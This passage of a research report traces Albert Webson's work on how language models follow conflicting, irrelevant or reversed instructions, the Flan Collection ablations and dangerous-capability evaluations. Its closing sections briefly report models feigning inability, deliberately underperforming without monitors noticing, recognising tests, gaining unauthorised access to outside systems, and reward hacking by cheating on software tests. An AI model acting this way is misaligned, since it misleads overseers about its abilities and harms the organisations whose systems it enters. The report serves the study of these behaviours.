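A small pilot study also weakened the few-shot evidence by showing that a person can understand a misleading instruction and still learn to disregard it. Undergraduates each answered 32 questions under a single template, and only eight were told after each question whether their answer was right by the standards of NLI. One of the eight had been told to judge paraphrases but soon switched to NLI after noticing that "comprehensiveness is not a factor". Another, with the grammar template, never settled on one task. Webson and colleagues say that instruction-tuned models "largely match" people when both get examples, but fall short when neither does.

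### Newer models and conflicting instructions

Larger and newer models mostly obey an instruction that conflicts with the obvious task, while small ones often do not. The clearest evidence comes from Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, who tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They asked for an incorrect option in multiple-choice questions, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They then measured how often each model gave the ordinary answer anyway:

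failure rate = questions answered correctly under both instructions ÷ questions answered correctly under the normal instruction

Because the formula counts only questions that a model can already answer, it largely deals with the competence objection. These are some of the failure rates, in per cent:

| Parameters | School reading questions | School science questions | Film reviews | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
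|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 79.8 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 98.0 | 92.1 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 25.1 | 20.1 | 49.9 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 17.7 |

The largest model was usually the best at following instructions, although on MultiArith it did worse than the 9-billion-parameter model. At intermediate sizes, wording could still determine whether a model followed an instruction. On a set of financial sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57% over three wordings of the instruction, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so it must have almost always followed at least one wording and almost always failed to follow another.

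Farajidizaji and Raina had switched off the models' written reasoning, which may have affected their results. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) is a set of 1,012 requests that go against habits models pick up in fine-tuning, including requests for deliberately wrong answers. On the English requests for wrong answers, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 93.9%, Claude 4 Opus 90.3% and GPT-5 75.3%, all with reasoning. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, scored 30.8%. The largest Qwen3 model scored 58.4% in its reasoning version and 21.9% in its ordinary one. But OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored only 32.6% even with reasoning. Some of these failures may come from training against false statements, in which case they reflect conflicting instructions more than a failure to understand the prompt.

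Models of that period also had trouble following instructions when the text they were given contained a task of its own. *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (2025) tested models including GPT-4o by asking them to translate, proofread or restyle such texts. When the task in the text was a question, the models followed the original instruction only about 5% of the time, mostly because they answered the question instead. T0++ had similarly judged whether one sentence followed from another when the template asked about something else.

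Models also do not always ignore irrelevant instructions as easily as people did. *KCIF* (2024) added instructions that could not apply, such as one to add one to a numerical answer when the answer was a word. Most such additions reduced the performance of the leading models of the time by 10–15%.

*Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) extended the work on irrelevant templates by searching for the ones that worked best. One model wrote prompts about personas, rituals or tone, a filter rejected any that mentioned the task, and the search kept and varied the most successful prompts. On seven tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 averaged 73.2% with the resulting prompts, 68.0% with prompts that another program had optimised for each test, and 59.8% with a standard request to reason step by step. For three smaller models, the irrelevant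 prompts roughly matched the best alternative.

These prompts were irrelevant in content, but the search had picked them using questions with known answers, so they differ greatly from a random remark about zoning. The models could also see the questions, and a mathematics problem hardly needs an instruction to solve it. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the 27-billion-parameter model did about as well with gibberish prompts (55.2%) as with readable ones (54.4%). The gibberish kept the instructions for formatting answers, which may account for part of the gain.

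Batorski and colleagues also report that irrelevant prompts often steer behaviour better than direct commands. This was true of some tasks, such as always choosing the first option, but plain instructions about numbers worked much better on their largest model. When told to give a prime number whatever the problem, it did so 65.7% of the time, compared with 15.4% with the irrelevant prompts found by the search.

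## Work at Google and Anthropic

At Google, Webson returned to the kind of training that had produced T0, now with far more data. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou et al., 2023) tested which parts of an instruction-tuning method mattered. Shayne Longpre led the study while a student researcher at Google, and Webson is the fourth of its 11 authors. The computer-science bibliography DBLP also lists Webson as one of 31 authors on *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022). This report relies on that listing and covers only the paper's authorship.

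### What went into the Flan Collection

The collection has 1,836 tasks, most of them from earlier projects. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2023), another Google paper that Webson co-authored, breaks the total down by source. Super-Natural Instructions, a public set of tasks with detailed written instructions, supplied 1,554. Another 193 came from the prompts behind T0, and 80 came from an expanded version of Google's FLAN data. The remaining 9 were reasoning tasks.

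The T0 team had trained its model only on zero-shot prompts. Longpre and colleagues mixed these with few-shot prompts and chain-of-thought prompts, whose target answers spell out the reasoning first. Like the T0 team, they also included inverted tasks, such as writing a question to fit an answer, although with more than 1,800 tasks it was no longer obvious that these would help. They also gave each source a weight that set its share of the training data.

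To measure what each part of the recipe contributed, they fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5 on the full recipe, then repeated the training with one part left out each time. The table gives zero-shot and then few-shot scores, in per cent. The familiar tasks are eight question-answering and NLI datasets that also appear in the training collection. The collection excludes MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBH, which has 23 hard tasks from BIG-bench.

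| Training recipe | Familiar tasks | Chain-of-thought tasks | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 73.8 / 74.8 | 35.8 / 34.1 | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 |
| No chain of thought | 73.3 / 73.2 | 28.8 / 24.6 | 47.5 / 46.9 | 18.2 / 30.0 |
| No inverted tasks | 73.8 / 74.1 | 32.2 / 23.5 | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 |
| No balancing of sources | 71.2 / 73.1 | 32.3 / 30.5 | 45.4 / 45.8 | 15.1 / 24.3 |
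| No few-shot prompts | 72.5 / 62.2 | 38.9 / 28.6 | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 |

Inversion made almost no difference to familiar tasks but raised scores by 8.6 points on zero-shot MMLU and 11.2 on few-shot MMLU. Few-shot prompts mainly helped few-shot performance. They also raised the zero-shot MMLU score by three points, although the team had expected a trade-off between the two settings. The paper reports that mixing prompt types improves performance in every setting, but its table shows two exceptions. Without few-shot prompts, the model did slightly better on zero-shot BBH and zero-shot chain-of-thought tasks.

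The benefit of balancing is less clear. In the table, every score fell without it. But in a separate experiment, moving from equal weights to the team's chosen ones raised the MMLU score only from 47.3% to 48.1% and lowered the chain-of-thought score from 41.4% to 40.1%. In the same experiment, a source's size was a poor guide to its value. Removing T0's 193 tasks lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points, the largest drop from removing any source, while removing Super-Natural Instructions, which had about 85% of all the tasks, lowered it by half a point. The team used these results to narrow down the weights and settled the rest by "practitioner's intuition".

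The T5 model trained with the full recipe scored 50.3% on zero-shot MMLU and 52.4% on few-shot MMLU, compared with 46.1% and 34.1% for the same model trained only on P3, T0's training data. On zero-shot BBH, the two models scored about the same, at 26.2% and 26.0%. Much of the improvement over P3 was therefore in handling worked examples, which P3's prompts had never included.

The study also bears on the disagreement between the T0 and FLAN teams about small models. Wei and colleagues had suggested that learning many tasks might use up a small model's capacity. Longpre and colleagues trained five sizes of T5 on between 8 tasks and the full set. Scores on familiar tasks peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell slightly, which fits that idea. But MMLU scores kept rising with the number of tasks for every size except the smallest, with 80 million parameters. At least for models built like T5,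 any capacity limit on handling new tasks is far below the 8 billion parameters at which FLAN had failed.

Flan-T5, the model this recipe produced, was trained on NLI, among other tasks. That is a simple explanation for why it tended to do NLI even when Webson's later prompts were for a different task. T0++ showed the same tendency, though it had not been trained on NLI.

Shen and colleagues then applied the Flan data to mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many small networks and a router picks one or two of them for each token. This lets a model have many more parameters without doing more computation. They compared an 11-billion-parameter T5 with a 395-billion-parameter mixture that needs the same computation per token. Before instruction tuning, both scored about 25% on MMLU, the level of guessing. Afterwards, T5 scored 52.6% and the mixture 55.6%. The difference was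 bigger in the paper's overall average, where the mixture gained 36.4 points and T5 gained 24.0, but the mixture had started at 0.0% on BBH. A score that far below guessing suggests that it wasn't answering in the required format, so some of its gain probably came from learning the format.

### Reversed labels

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues studied swapped answer words in much larger models. Webson is the fifth of 11 authors. The team gave each model worked examples with the labels reversed, so that every positive film review was labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". A model could then answer according to the usual meanings of the words or follow the pattern in the examples.

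The researchers kept the true labels for scoring, so a low score meant that the model had followed the reversal. For a model that reversed every one of its answers,

accuracy with reversed labels = 100% − accuracy with normal labels

They used six classification tasks, including RTE, with 16 solved examples for each label and 100 test questions per task. The prompts had no instructions, only the words "Input" and "Output". The models' parameters did not change, whereas most models in Webson and Pavlick's study had learned by fine-tuning.

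The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with all of them reversed. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer, so it followed the examples most of the time. Accuracy in Google's PaLM family of models fell as low as 31%. Smaller models mostly answered as if the labels were normal, and their scores often stayed above 50%.

The paper concludes that the ability to override a word's usual meaning emerges with size, but part of this claim is circular. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, dropped only to about the level of guessing, and the team classed it as a "small" model because it behaved like one. OpenAI had also not published the sizes of its newer models. PaLM is the better test because its three versions had the same training data and differed only in size.

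A second experiment replaced the labels with the unrelated words "foo" and "bar". Small models lost a lot of accuracy, while large ones lost very little. On RTE, with eight examples per label, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters were near chance, the 540-billion-parameter model was well above it, and OpenAI's code-davinci-002 passed 80%. In Webson and Pavlick's earlier experiments, models had struggled to reach 60% with arbitrary words after 64 examples. That now looks like a limit of those models rather than of language models in general.

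Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did better than the original with unrelated labels, by 9.6 points at the 8-billion-parameter size. It was much less likely to follow reversed labels, and no version scored below chance even when every label in the prompt was reversed. Instruction tuning had improved the models' ability to learn new labels but had strengthened their reliance on the usual meanings of familiar ones even more. Wei and colleagues leave open whether the tuned models had learned more about those meanings or just relied on them more.

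This may not hold for all instruction tuning. text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations, reversed its answers more completely than PaLM did. The result for Flan-PaLM may therefore come from Flan's training data, where the answers use words in their normal senses. The team did not compare OpenAI's tuned and untuned models because it could not tell whether they had started from the same model.

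It is also unclear whether a model should follow reversed labels. Nothing in the prompt stated that the reversal was deliberate, and a person who saw a glowing review marked "negative" might reasonably suspect a mistake. The experiment shows which source of information a model follows when two conflict, which is a narrower question than whether it understood the task.

### Grammar from ambiguous examples

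Mueller and colleagues, with Webson as second author, tested what models learn when the examples fit two different rules. One task was to turn a statement into a yes/no question, for example by moving "have" to the front of "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn". A model could choose the word to move by finding the main verb phrase or by taking the first auxiliary verb, and both rules give the right answer for all eight examples in the prompt.

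The two rules gave different answers on the test sentences. In "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", the first auxiliary is "have", but the correct question begins with "Haven't". A model that had learned the grammatical rule could score 100% on such sentences, and one that had learned the positional shortcut would score 0%. A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, tested whether a model made the verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun.

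Most of the models did well on sentences like those in the prompt, but they varied widely on sentences for which the rules gave different answers. Size did not explain the differences. The 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama did much better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at forming questions, and code-davinci-002 beat every other GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 model. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to training on computer code, which is plausible, but their CodeLlama was also instruction-tuned and their Llama 2 was not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code.

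Chain-of-thought examples, which spelled out the parts of each sentence, tended to make models better at forming questions from sentences like those in the prompt, but not from the new kind. Testing only the familiar kind would have made it look as if the explanations had taught the models grammar. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, also generalised worse than models fine-tuned on demonstrations, though the paper describes this finding as preliminary.

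### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Webson also co-authored Google's Gemini report, which is listed on Webson's Hugging Face author page, and two medical papers from 2024, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* and *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* appeared in March 2024, and DBLP lists Mary Phuong as first author and Webson as fifteenth of 27. For that paper, this report relies on the DBLP record, which doesn't include the test designs, the results or Webson's role.

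*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) explains the general purpose of such tests. A developer who trains a general-purpose model may unintentionally give it skills in deception, hacking or weapons design, and may not foresee them. Dangerous-capability evaluations therefore test how far a model is capable of causing extreme harm. According to the paper, the riskiest cases will probably involve several of these skills together.

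When a model gives no useful answer to a dangerous request in these tests, it may lack the knowledge, or its safety training may have taught it to refuse. Webson and Pavlick's tests had a similar difficulty in separating competence from compliance. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should publish results from before and after they add safeguards. Outside researchers rarely have access to the model without those safeguards.

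That paper shows a way around the problem. The researchers estimated what models knew from multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for models to answer, and used an open-ended version to measure how often they complied with dangerous requests. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 had similar knowledge, with accuracies of 70–75%, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but knew less, with accuracies of 55% and 45%. A test of refusals alone would have made o1 look as limited as Gemini. The multiple-choice scores are only a lower bound on what the models could do without safeguards, and carrying out an attack takes more than answering chemistry questions.

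A model can also obscure its abilities. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported in February 2025 that Claude models sometimes said they were unable to do a harmful version of a task they could otherwise perform. In March 2025 it reported that models could deliberately underperform in machine-learning research without simple monitors detecting it. By January 2026 the company was revising Petri, its automated tool for testing models' behaviour, to handle models that recognise when they are being tested. In March 2026 it described a way to measure how easily a model can tell a test from real use.

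Anthropic has also published evidence from outside the tests, an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. An evaluation can show beforehand that a model has the skills to do this, but these incidents raise the question of when a model will use those skills.

### Anthropic and reward hacking

The record of Webson's work at Anthropic is short. The online bibliography lists one 2025 paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, dated November. RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims or behaviour its developers did not intend. Judging by its title, the paper reports misalignment that emerged from reward hacking. This description is based only on the bibliographic record.

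That record gives no employer, job title or starting date, and neither Anthropic's alignment page nor the index of its blog mentions Webson. The index shows that the company was already studying reward hacking. In January 2025 Anthropic reported that training a model on documents that merely discuss reward hacking could make the model more likely to hack rewards.

In October 2025, Anthropic described a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. Researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on software tests, but added prompts that explicitly asked for the cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat. The request in the training prompt changed what the model learned from the examples, whereas models in Webson and Pavlick's few-shot experiments had learned much the same thing whether the prompts were sensible or irrelevant.
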